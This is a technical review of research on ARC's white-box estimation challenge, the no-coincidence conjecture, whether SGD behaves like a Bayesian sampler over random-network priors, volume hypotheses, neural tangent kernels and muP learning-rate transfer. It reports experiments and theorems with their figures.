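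The estimates are differentiable, so gradient descent can use them in place of a sampled loss. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than SGD with similar compute per step. One possible reason is that sampling errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, whereas the errors of a deterministic estimate can persist.

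No version yet has good guarantees for trained networks. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, which a method that keeps only the lowest orders would miss. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests giving the estimator "advice" about which cumulants to track and updating this advice after every training step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) argues for following training because the structure of the finished weights might be hidden. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same could be true of a network.

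### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition on the same task. Contestants submit a program that receives a random ReLU network's weights and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer. According to AIcrowd, the score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, or by one half if the share is smaller than that. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling.

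The organisers changed the networks twice, as AIcrowd describes in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | L/N | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 0.031 | 6.8 × 10^10 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 0.125 | 2.7 × 10^11 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.016 | 2.2 × 10^12 |

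The Phase 1 budget allows roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveyed contestants' published methods and found that variations on sampling did best at 32 layers. Propagating means and covariances gave a mean squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling. Under the He rule, an error in the estimated means passes through each layer almost unchanged, so the errors from 32 layers add up. Third cumulants gave a 46-fold gain at four layers but only a 1.3-fold gain at 32.

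The best published score, 1.44 × 10^−7, came from choosing the inputs carefully. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the average over Gaussian inputs is the average input length times the average output over inputs of length one. Two teams independently replaced random directions with the same fixed set of 66,048, which gives the exact average for any polynomial of degree up to five. Another team reached 1.55 × 10^−7 by identifying neurons that are almost always on or off and using its samples for the rest.

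Analytic estimates were more useful when combined with sampling. One contestant sampled the network, compared the sixth-layer activations with their calculated means, and used the difference to correct the final estimate, which reduced the error by a factor of 2.4. But the survey covers only part of the field. The leading entries had mean squared errors of a few times 10^−9, about a hundredth of the best published figure, and their authors had not explained their methods.

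The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant propagation a better chance. Their depth-to-width ratio, L/N, is the same as in Wu and colleagues' test with four layers of 256 neurons, so the method should be about as accurate as it was in that test if the conjectured error law holds. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. A contestant's forum post gives 15 November as the date for announcing the winners, but no final results appear to have been published by early December.

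### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as sampling for any architecture, given a short explanation of the network's structure. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) investigated a stronger version, in which the estimator always beats sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. They found such estimators for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim, with a proof checked in Lean. The counterexample refutes a version that counts queries, and extending it to computing time may need a further assumption. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, but Hilton and colleagues now think the principle is slightly less likely to be true.

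The no-coincidence principle is the related idea that when something happens that seemed extremely unlikely by a rough calculation, there is a structural reason for it. The computational no-coincidence conjecture makes this precise for reversible circuits, which map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings without losing information. It concerns the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about 2^−n of giving such an output, so the expected number that do is about 2^n. The probability that none does is around e^(−2^n).

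The conjecture states that a fast algorithm exists for checking proposed explanations of this property. It receives a circuit and an explanation, whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit, and must meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some explanation makes the algorithm accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes it accept.

Dunbar and Aaronson, whose 2025 work Wu and colleagues cite, proposed wide random networks as a baseline for this conjecture, in place of the random circuits above. A useful baseline must make the property very unlikely by chance. Suppose the property is that a network gives a positive output on all 2^n binary inputs. If the outputs were independent, its probability would be 2^(−2^n). But a deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output on every input, so it has the property almost half the time and there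 is no coincidence to explain.

A wide, deep network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent if the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over a standard Gaussian input. With no biases and a signal variance that stays at 1, the activation function's Hermite series gives the correlation map as a power series in C, the correlation between two inputs' signals. The coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. A zero average removes the constant term, and nonlinearity makes the coefficient of C less than 1. Each layer therefore shrinks any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, and repeated layers drive it to 0.

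Tanh meets the condition, but ReLU does so only after subtracting its average output of 0.40. With that shift, and with weights rescaled to keep the variance at 1, the correlation between two inputs falls from 0.5 to 0.05 after ten layers. In an ordinary ReLU network under the He rule, it rises to about 0.90.

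## Testing whether the initial distribution predicts what training finds

According to the Bayesian-sampler hypothesis, training finds a function with roughly the probability that random weights compute it, given that they fit the training data. If gradient descent's choice of function were unrelated to the initial distribution, that distribution would be little help in predicting what trained networks compute. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the hypothesis on standard datasets in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), and researchers have since debated how far it holds.

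### Random sampling and Bayes' rule

Let S be a training set of m labelled examples. Imagine drawing random networks and discarding every one that gets a training label wrong. Among those that remain, the share computing the function f is

$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}\ \text{ if } f \text{ fits } S \text{ (otherwise 0)}, \qquad P(S) = \sum_{f \text{ fits } S} P(f).$$

For zero training error, Bayes' rule takes the probability that a random network computes f, for each function f that fits the training set S, and divides it by the marginal likelihood P(S), the chance that a random network fits all of S. Because P(S) is the same for every f, functions that fit the data keep their relative probabilities from before training.

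Let P_SGD(f | S) be the probability that a training run, started from random weights, ends at f. The hypothesis is that P_SGD and P_B are nearly equal. This need not hold, as the threshold neuron with two binary inputs shows. Suppose the only training example gives input 11 the label 1. Three functions fit it, "x₁", "x₂" and "x₁ or x₂", with prior probabilities of 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. These sum to P(S) = 1/2, so dividing by P(S) gives P_B values of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

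Gradient descent on this example raises both weights by equal amounts. Half of all neurons fit the example from the start. The rest move until w₁ + w₂ just exceeds zero. One weight is still negative at that point, so they compute "x₁" or "x₂". If training continues with a standard classification loss, both weights eventually become positive in every neuron.

| Function | Random sampling | Gradient descent, stopped at first fit | Gradient descent, continued |
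|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

So the hypothesis needs testing, and the answer can depend on when training stops.

### From the chance of fitting to the test error

P(S) also limits how badly a randomly sampled network can generalise. A function that mislabels a fraction ε of all inputs fits m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Averaged over training sets, the functions that have a larger error than ε and still fit the data therefore have a total prior probability of at most e^(−εm). By Markov's inequality, this total exceeds e^(−εm)/δ for at most a fraction δ of training sets. For all other training sets, dividing by P(S) gives

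$$P_B(\text{error} > \varepsilon \mid S) \le \frac{e^{-\varepsilon m}}{\delta\,P(S)} .$$

Apart from the term for δ, the error ε is unlikely to be much above ln(1/P(S))/m. This is a form of the PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bound, which Mingard and colleagues write as P(S) ≲ e^(−mε).

If all labellings were equally likely, P(S) would be 2^−m and the bound on the error would be ln 2, or 0.69, which is higher than the 0.5 error of random guessing. With 10,000 examples, a bound of 2% requires a P(S) of about 10^−87, far larger than the 10^−3010 that a uniform prior would give. P(S) is at least the prior probability of the true function, so if that probability is one in a million, 64 examples are enough for a bound of about 22%.

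The bound applies to networks drawn at random. Extending it to trained networks requires the Bayesian-sampler hypothesis, or something close to it.

### Comparing the two probabilities on real data

To estimate P_SGD, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment. They started each network from fresh random weights and stopped training after the first epoch in which it labelled every training example correctly. They then recorded its labels on a test set of 50 or 100 examples and used that string of labels to represent the function.

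They could not estimate P_B in the same way, because a random network almost never fits 10,000 images, so they used the infinite-width Gaussian process instead. For squared loss, they treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1, sampled the process's predictions exactly, and took the signs. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, required an approximation called expectation propagation.

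In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images for training and 100 for testing. They sampled a million trained networks and made a million draws from the Gaussian process. Out of 2^100 possible labellings of the test images, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods typically gave a common labelling probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples covered 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. Average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

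Convolutional networks on clothing images, a recurrent network on film reviews and a small network on radar data gave similar results, as did several variants of SGD. Adding max pooling (keeping only the largest value in each patch) to the convolutional network made the most common labelling with one error more likely under both methods.

The agreement is less surprising than it might seem with 2^100 possible labellings. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a labelling is roughly a product of 100 probabilities, one per image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same few digits, at about the same rates, will therefore give similar probabilities to all the common labellings. Sampling cannot reach the rare labellings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two probabilities agree for those.

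Training settings still affect how well a network generalises. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, even though the prior was unchanged. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the error to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. In their view, the prior explains why networks with more parameters than data generalise at all, while tuning accounts for some generalising better than others.

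The match was much weaker when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The trained networks' average error was then 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for the Gaussian process. Labellings found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian-process draws but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues argue that if the region of weights for one function is many orders of magnitude larger than the others, more starting points probably lead to it. Noisy labels make the regions more similar in size, so other influences on training have more effect. Consistent with this, the match on clean digits became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

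### Weakening the preference for simple functions

One way to test whether the prior causes good generalisation is to change the prior and see whether generalisation changes with it. This is a stronger test than correlating P_B with P_SGD, which does not show causation. ReLU networks are unsuitable because their prior hardly depends on the weight variance. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses tanh networks, whose preference for simple functions weakens as they move into the chaotic phase.

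The researchers used networks with ten hidden layers of 40 neurons to represent Boolean functions of seven bits. For each setting of σ_w, which ranged from 1 to 8, they estimated the prior from 10^8 random draws and measured each function's complexity by Lempel–Ziv compression. They then trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on target functions of varying complexity, using 64 of the 128 inputs for training and the other 64 for testing. Each target had 1,000 runs from different initial weights, and each run continued until the network made no training errors.

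On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks generalised much worse than the σ_w = 1 networks. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. The σ_w = 1 networks usually found functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually found more complex ones.

The σ_w = 8 networks do badly, even though their prior still strongly favours simple functions, because complex functions are far more numerous. Only one function fits the training data and gets every test input right, but 7.6 million fit the data and get five test inputs wrong, and 1.8 × 10^18 fit it and get half of them wrong. A learner that chose uniformly among all functions that fit would do no better than guessing. The number of functions grows with complexity, and at σ_w = 1 the prior falls fast enough to offset this growth, but at σ_w = 8 it falls more slowly, so complex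 functions together have most of the probability.

In another test, this time with 100 training inputs, the researchers discarded every solution whose complexity exceeded a cutoff. The uniform learner's error rose in proportion to the cutoff. The error of the σ_w = 1 networks hardly changed once the cutoff passed the target's complexity, because they rarely found anything more complex than the target. In 10,000 samples for each setting, the σ_w = 1 networks found no solutions with complexity above about 70, and the σ_w = 8 networks found none below it.

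Changing σ_w also changes the gradients, so part of the harm could come from training itself. To address this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained functions without using any information about training:

$$P(K\mid S) \propto P(K)\,(1-\varepsilon_K)^m .$$

P(K) is the probability that an untrained network computes a function of complexity K. The second factor is the chance that a function with error ε_K fits m examples. The researchers averaged this factor over the five functions closest to the target at each complexity, but using one function or 50 made little difference. For three targets and several training-set sizes, the prediction matched the main trends in the SGD results at both values of σ_w. This is good evidence that the prior drives the effect, although grouping functions by complexity hides any differences within each group.

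Test error also rose with both σ_w and depth in tanh networks of width 200 trained on images, either 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. These systems are too large for the calculation above, so the evidence from images is only qualitative. The researchers also could not make the preference for simplicity much stronger than it is at σ_w = 1. They note that their method does not account for feature learning, because the Gaussian process has none.

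### Guess and check

The volume hypothesis, a related claim about random networks alone, is that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise fill most of the volume. Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* by drawing weights uniformly at random until a network labelled every training example correctly. With few training examples, these networks reached test accuracies comparable to those of networks trained with SGD. A gradient-free search method gave a similar result.

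Guess and check needs no Gaussian process or other approximation, but the number of guesses rises very quickly with the number of training examples. If random networks were no more likely to produce the correct labels than any others, fitting 16 examples from two classes would take about 65,000 guesses, and fitting 32 would take about four billion.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn the initial weights for SGD uniformly between −1 and 1, making them far larger than under the He rule. Once such a network fits the data, its outputs are so large that the loss and its gradients almost vanish, and learning stops early. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 examples to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart. With the large weights, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy and guess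 and check 82.8%. With properly scaled weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because the scale of the weights does not affect the labels these networks assign.

They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. Further training improved almost all of these networks, even though they already fitted the training data perfectly. So SGD moved from typical solutions to less common, better ones.

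Wider networks generalised better under SGD, but guess-and-check accuracy stayed about the same, as did the probability of fitting the data at random. The infinite-width theory predicts this for random networks, since P(f) approaches a fixed limit as the width grows. Because width had so little effect on the random networks, the prior cannot explain why it helps SGD. Extra depth lowered guess-and-check accuracy and either lowered SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

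Chiang and colleagues concluded that width helps random networks after comparing networks grouped by a loss normalised by the sizes of the weight matrices. When Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with a normalisation based on how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. Average test accuracy is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on the choice of normalisation.

Their experiments used at most 32 training examples and two classes. The results are strong evidence against the volume hypothesis in that range, but they cannot show what happens with more data.

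### Measuring volumes without waiting for a lucky guess

Physicists face a similar problem when they count rare states of a material, and their methods work with larger training sets. They call the logarithm of a volume of states its entropy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, measured entropy for a small network that separated two-dimensional points arranged in spirals. Among weights with no training errors, networks with very high test accuracy occupied the largest volume, and this accuracy was higher for deeper networks.

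In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to several kinds of task. The 2025 preprint describes networks of up to a million parameters. At low training loss, the networks that filled the most volume in weight space usually generalised better than those found by SGD. This supports the volume hypothesis but counts against the idea that SGD samples weights in proportion to volume. If it did, its networks should generalise equally well. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

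*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares robustness instead of accuracy. Networks sampled from the high-entropy region and networks trained with AdamW, another variant of SGD, both learned a modular arithmetic task and then had to memorise noisy data. Test accuracy on the original task stayed at about 95% for the high-entropy networks but dropped to about 75% for the trained ones, so here too, gradient training had found atypical weights.

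Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that these findings conflicted with Peleg and Hein's because the training sets differed in size. They covered the range in between with small convolutional networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1. Volume then becomes a count, g(A, Q), of the networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. They estimated it with the Wang–Landau algorithm:

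1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few random weights and compute the new network's accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. This steers the search away from combinations that are already known to be common.
4. Multiply the estimate of g at the current pair by a factor greater than 1.
5. When the search has visited all pairs about equally often, replace the factor with its square root. Stop when it is very close to 1.

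The search reaches rare combinations as often as common ones, so it can compare counts that differ by many orders of magnitude. The longest run took 645 hours. For the base model of about 76,000 weights, the table shows the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors, alongside the test accuracy gradient descent reaches on the same architecture. The last column, calculated from these accuracies, is the typical network's test error divided by that of gradient descent.

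| Dataset | Training examples | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

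Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes as the training set grows. This holds in percentage points, with some exceptions, such as a deeper model on MNIST, where the gap rose from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. For the base model on MNIST, the gap narrowed partly because both accuracies approached 100%, but the ratio of errors grew. Gradient descent made 1.7 times fewer errors at 30 examples and 2.2 times fewer at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, both the gap and the ratio fell.

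The size of the training set therefore explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. With 600 examples, random networks never did as well as those trained by gradient descent, whereas Yang and colleagues found typical networks that did better than SGD. The two experiments also use different kinds of weights. Pakman and colleagues restricted each weight to −1 or 1. Gradient descent cannot change such weights in small steps, so they trained with a method that keeps continuous weights and rounds them. They acknowledge that their typical and trained networks may both behave differently from ordinary networks.

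### What theory guarantees

There is a mathematical reason to expect random networks that fit the data to generalise when the target is simple. If a small network computes the target, a large network can contain a copy of it, and many settings of the remaining weights leave the output almost unchanged. Good solutions therefore occupy a large volume of weight space.

Earlier proofs of this kind mostly assumed weights from a discrete set. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the argument to continuous weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range. Continuous weights make the proof harder because an exact copy of the small network has zero volume, so the copy must keep working when every weight changes slightly. Suppose a ReLU network of width w and depth d approximates the target closely. A random network of width N and depth L that fits m examples then has, with high probability,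 an error of at most order

$$\frac{w\,d\,N L}{m},$$

ignoring logarithms and constants. Error here means the probability that the output differs from the target by more than a fixed tolerance. The bound grows in proportion to the width, while the number of weights grows as its square. For a target that needs ten neurons in each of three layers, and a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000, compared with about ten million weights.

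The theorem also covers the case where a small fraction η of the labels is wrong and the network must fit them anyway. The error is then of order Nη for suitably chosen depth and m. At width N = 1,000, this is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong. The factor of N may be pessimistic, since Peleg and Hein's guess-and-check networks did not get worse with width.

Madhow and Wang show that neural networks can generalise without a sophisticated optimiser when a small network explains the data. Their theorem doesn't compare random networks with trained ones, so networks trained with SGD could still generalise better.

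### The volume around one trained network

None of these methods can handle a language model, because the chance of drawing one at random is too small to estimate by counting. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead start from the trained weights and find how far the weights can move before the network's behaviour changes. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, usually with a limit of 0.01 nats. The local volume is the probability that the initial distribution assigns to the region within this limit, counting only points that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line without exceeding the limit.

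To estimate the volume, they choose random directions u and find the distance r(u) along each at which the divergence reaches the limit. For a network with p parameters and a uniform measure, the volume is proportional to the average of r(u)^p. With millions of parameters, this average depends almost entirely on a few rare directions in which the network is unusually insensitive to parameter changes. Plain sampling nearly always misses these directions, so the estimate is too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

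Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling insensitive directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. The Adam optimiser already stores the curvature information this requires. Because the estimator is unbiased and never negative, it is very unlikely to be far above the true value, so when two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is better.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability of drawing a network like the trained one from the initial distribution is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is roughly 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits often used to store a weight. This probability may be a large underestimate, and it also reflects how far training has moved the weights from their typical initial values.

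The local volume of Pythia shrank during training, as one would expect if a network's behaviour becomes more complex as it learns. To test whether local volume is linked to generalisation, Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters twice, once normally and once with an extra loss term that encouraged errors on a separate set of images. The second version generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume. But its volume was larger than the first version's for much of training and became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when the two versions' performance on new images also began to diverge.

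This result agrees with the volume hypothesis but supports it only weakly. A local volume covers the region around a single solution, while P(f) adds up every region of weights that computes the same function. The local volume also doesn't measure how often training ends in that region. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample exactly from the Bayesian distribution. Within one low-loss region, gradient descent shrinks the spread of the weights much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so the weights don't end up distributed as Bayes' rule requires. Scherlis and Belrose find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given region is proportional to that region's volume.

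A direct test would measure the volume of starting points from which training reaches a given behaviour, since this is almost exactly P_SGD. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating this volume from how small changes in the initial weights alter the final weights, but they have not yet done so.

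## Judging when training leaves the initial state behind

The less the hidden layers change during training, the better the initial state predicts the result. With the usual scaling of the weights, this change shrinks towards zero as the width grows, and an explicit formula then gives the result from the starting weights and the data. If the output weights are smaller and the learning rates are adjusted to match, the hidden layers change substantially at any width and the formula fails.

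### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose gradient descent takes very small steps to reduce the squared loss ½Σ(f(x_i) − y_i)², with learning rate η. Each parameter θ_p moves against its own gradient, and by the chain rule the output at any input x changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\eta\sum_{i}\Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

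The neural tangent kernel Θ measures how much correcting the output at one input changes the output at another. The equation holds for a network of any size, but the gradients depend on the weights, so Θ is random at initialisation and generally changes during training.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in a very wide network Θ is neither random nor changing. They write each weight as a constant times ω/√N, draw ω from a standard Gaussian and train ω. This leaves the initial function as it was but rescales the gradients. As the hidden widths go to infinity one after another, Θ approaches a fixed kernel, which one can compute layer by layer alongside the kernel of initial outputs, K:

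$$\Theta^{(1)} = K^{(1)}, \qquad \Theta^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]\;\Theta^{(\ell)}(x,x').$$

Here u and v are the Gaussian pre-activations of the kernel recursion. The first term comes from training the last layer and the second from training the layers below it. When x = x′ and the signal is steady, the factor multiplying Θ^(ℓ) is the growth factor χ₁. Θ(x, x) therefore changes with depth differently in each phase, levelling off in the ordered phase, growing linearly at the edge of chaos and exponentially in the chaotic phase.

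The kernel stays constant because many tiny changes add up in the output but not in the kernel. In a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, each output weight is of order 1/√N. The gradient reaching each hidden neuron is therefore also of order 1/√N, and so is the shift in its pre-activation during training. The output sums N such shifts, each multiplied by a weight of order 1/√N. Since all these products change the output in the same direction, it changes by order 1. The kernel is an average over neurons, so it changes only about as much as a typical neuron does.

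Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, compared a network of width N with its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion of the output in the parameters around their starting values. They proved that, for squared loss and a small enough learning rate, the two outputs differ by at most order 1/√N throughout training. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change fell as 1/√N for the input and output weights and as 1/N for the weights between hidden layers. For the kernel, it fell at close to 1/N, faster than the proof guarantees.

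### Kernel regression and the Bayesian answer

With Θ constant, the equation for the outputs is linear and has an exact solution. If X denotes the training inputs and Θ∗ lists the kernel values between a new input x∗ and each of them, long training gives

$$f_\infty(x_*) = f_0(x_*) + \Theta_*^\top\,\Theta^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

This is kernel regression on the errors of the initial function f₀. The training error along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−ηλt), so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. Jacot and colleagues suggest this as a reason to stop early, before the network fits the noisier patterns.

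The Bayesian prediction uses K where gradient descent uses Θ. In the earlier example of two orthogonal inputs to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the He variance and no biases, K is 1 for an input with itself and 0.318 for the pair, while Θ is 2 and 0.318. Suppose the only training example has a target of 1.

| | Average prediction at the other input | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 |
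| Bayesian prediction | 0.318 | 0.90 |
| Gradient descent on the output layer only | 0.318 | 0.90 |
| Gradient descent on all layers | 0.159 | 0.92 |

Training only the output layer reproduces the Bayesian answer because the tangent kernel is then K. Training all the layers gives a different Gaussian distribution, and Lee and colleagues point out that it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. (Linear networks without biases are an exception because their tangent kernel is proportional to K.) The Bayesian-sampler hypothesis therefore holds only approximately in this limit. Lee and colleagues trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, and the mean and spread of their outputs followed the tangent-kernel formula throughout training. The Bayesian prediction was similar but visibly different.

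### When hidden features move

To see what stops the hidden layer from moving, take a network with a single input number, f(x) = Σ V_jφ(U_jx), where the U_j are of order 1 and the V_j have typical size v. One gradient step on the example (x₀, y), with error r = f(x₀) − y and separate learning rates for the two layers, changes the pre-activation of neuron j by

$$\Delta z_j(x) = -\eta_U\, r\,x_0x\,V_j\,\phi'(U_jx_0).$$

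To first order, the output changes by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta_V\, r\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi(U_jx_0)\phi(U_jx)\; -\; \eta_U\, r\,x_0x\sum_{j=1}^{N}V_j^2\,\phi'(U_jx_0)\phi'(U_jx).$$

The first sum is of order N and the second of order Nv². To keep the output bounded as N grows, η_V can be at most of order 1/N and η_U at most of order 1/(Nv²). A hidden pre-activation can then move by at most order η_U · v = 1/(Nv). This bound is 1/√N with the usual output weights, v = 1/√N, and so vanishes as the network widens, but it stays of order 1 at every width if v = 1/N.

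In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) use the smaller output weights in their maximal update parametrisation (μP). The table compares three scalings for this network, omitting constants that don't depend on width.

| | Standard | Tangent-kernel | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of output weights, v | 1/√N | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Learning rate of input weights | 1/N | 1 | N |
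| Learning rate of output weights | 1/N | 1/N | 1/N |
| Output before training | 1 | 1 | 1/√N |
| Change in a hidden pre-activation | 1/N^(3/2) | 1/√N | 1 |
| Output change due to the hidden layer | 1/N | 1 | 1 |
| Output change due to the output weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At width N = 10,000, the hidden pre-activations move by about a millionth under the standard scaling, a hundredth under the tangent-kernel scaling and 1 under μP. They move least under the standard scaling because it uses one learning rate for all weights, and the output layer limits that rate to order 1/N.

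In deeper networks, the last hidden layer moves by order 1/√N under the standard scaling, which vanishes as the width N grows. A learning rate of order 1/√N would move it by order 1, but the output would then grow as √N after one step. μP keeps the usual variance for the weights between hidden layers and trains them at a learning rate that doesn't depend on width.

Yang and Hu proved that, within a large family of scalings, if training changes the function without diverging, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows kernel gradient descent, but not both. The proof covers networks that use tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with width. The result applies only to the infinite-width limit, so a standard network of ordinary width can still learn features.

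Any scaling in this family that learns features must start with an output of zero in the limit. The trained function then does not vary between random starts, so there is no distribution of outcomes to compare with a Bayesian posterior. But at any given width, the prior over labels, P(f), is the same as under the standard scaling, because shrinking the output weights does not change the sign of any output if there is no output bias. Two networks can therefore have the same P(f) before training but move away from their initial states by very different amounts, so we cannot tell from P(f) whether training will stay close to the initial state.

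### Carrying a learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one

Under μP, a given learning rate changes each layer's activations by about the same amount at every width, so one can tune the rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. Yang and Hu found that the largest usable rate for ReLU networks with two hidden layers fell as 1/N under the standard scaling and stayed constant under μP. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves for linear networks that the best rate approaches a nonzero constant as width grows under μP, but shifts substantially with width under the other two scalings.

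The best learning rate can converge as width grows, but too slowly to be useful. Suppose that at width N the lowest achievable loss is within about N^−α of its limit, and the best learning rate is within about N^−β of its own. Near the optimum the loss is roughly quadratic in the logarithm of the rate, so if the curvature does not change with width, the extra loss from using a slightly wrong rate falls as N^−2β. This becomes negligible compared with the remaining gain from widening only if 2β > α. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, generalise this condition to curvature that varies with width. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) also stresses that convergence alone is not enough.

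Many open language models have used variants of μP, but recent experiments question the usual explanation of why it works. The derivation assumes that weight updates stay aligned with a layer's inputs. The N terms an aligned update adds to an output all have the same sign, so they don't partly cancel as they do with random weights, and the update has √N times the effect of random weights of the same size. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of this ratio in LLaMA language models, where it soon fell to about 1 regardless of width.

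After that point, activations change equally at all widths if the weights change by the same fraction at each width. Kosson and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, makes these fractions equal, provided the shrinkage doesn't fall along with the learning rate. They argue that μP mostly acts as a gentler start to training, and they were able to largely replace it with a stronger warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually.

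Kalra and Barkeshli found a different main cause, the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. They tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate μP from the standard rules in a transformer trained with the AdamW optimiser, and nearly all the benefit came from this rate. Their standard rule lowers it as 1/N, although looking up a token's vector involves no sum over the width. Raising it by a factor of N removed the instabilities in training and made the standard rules transfer about as well as μP.

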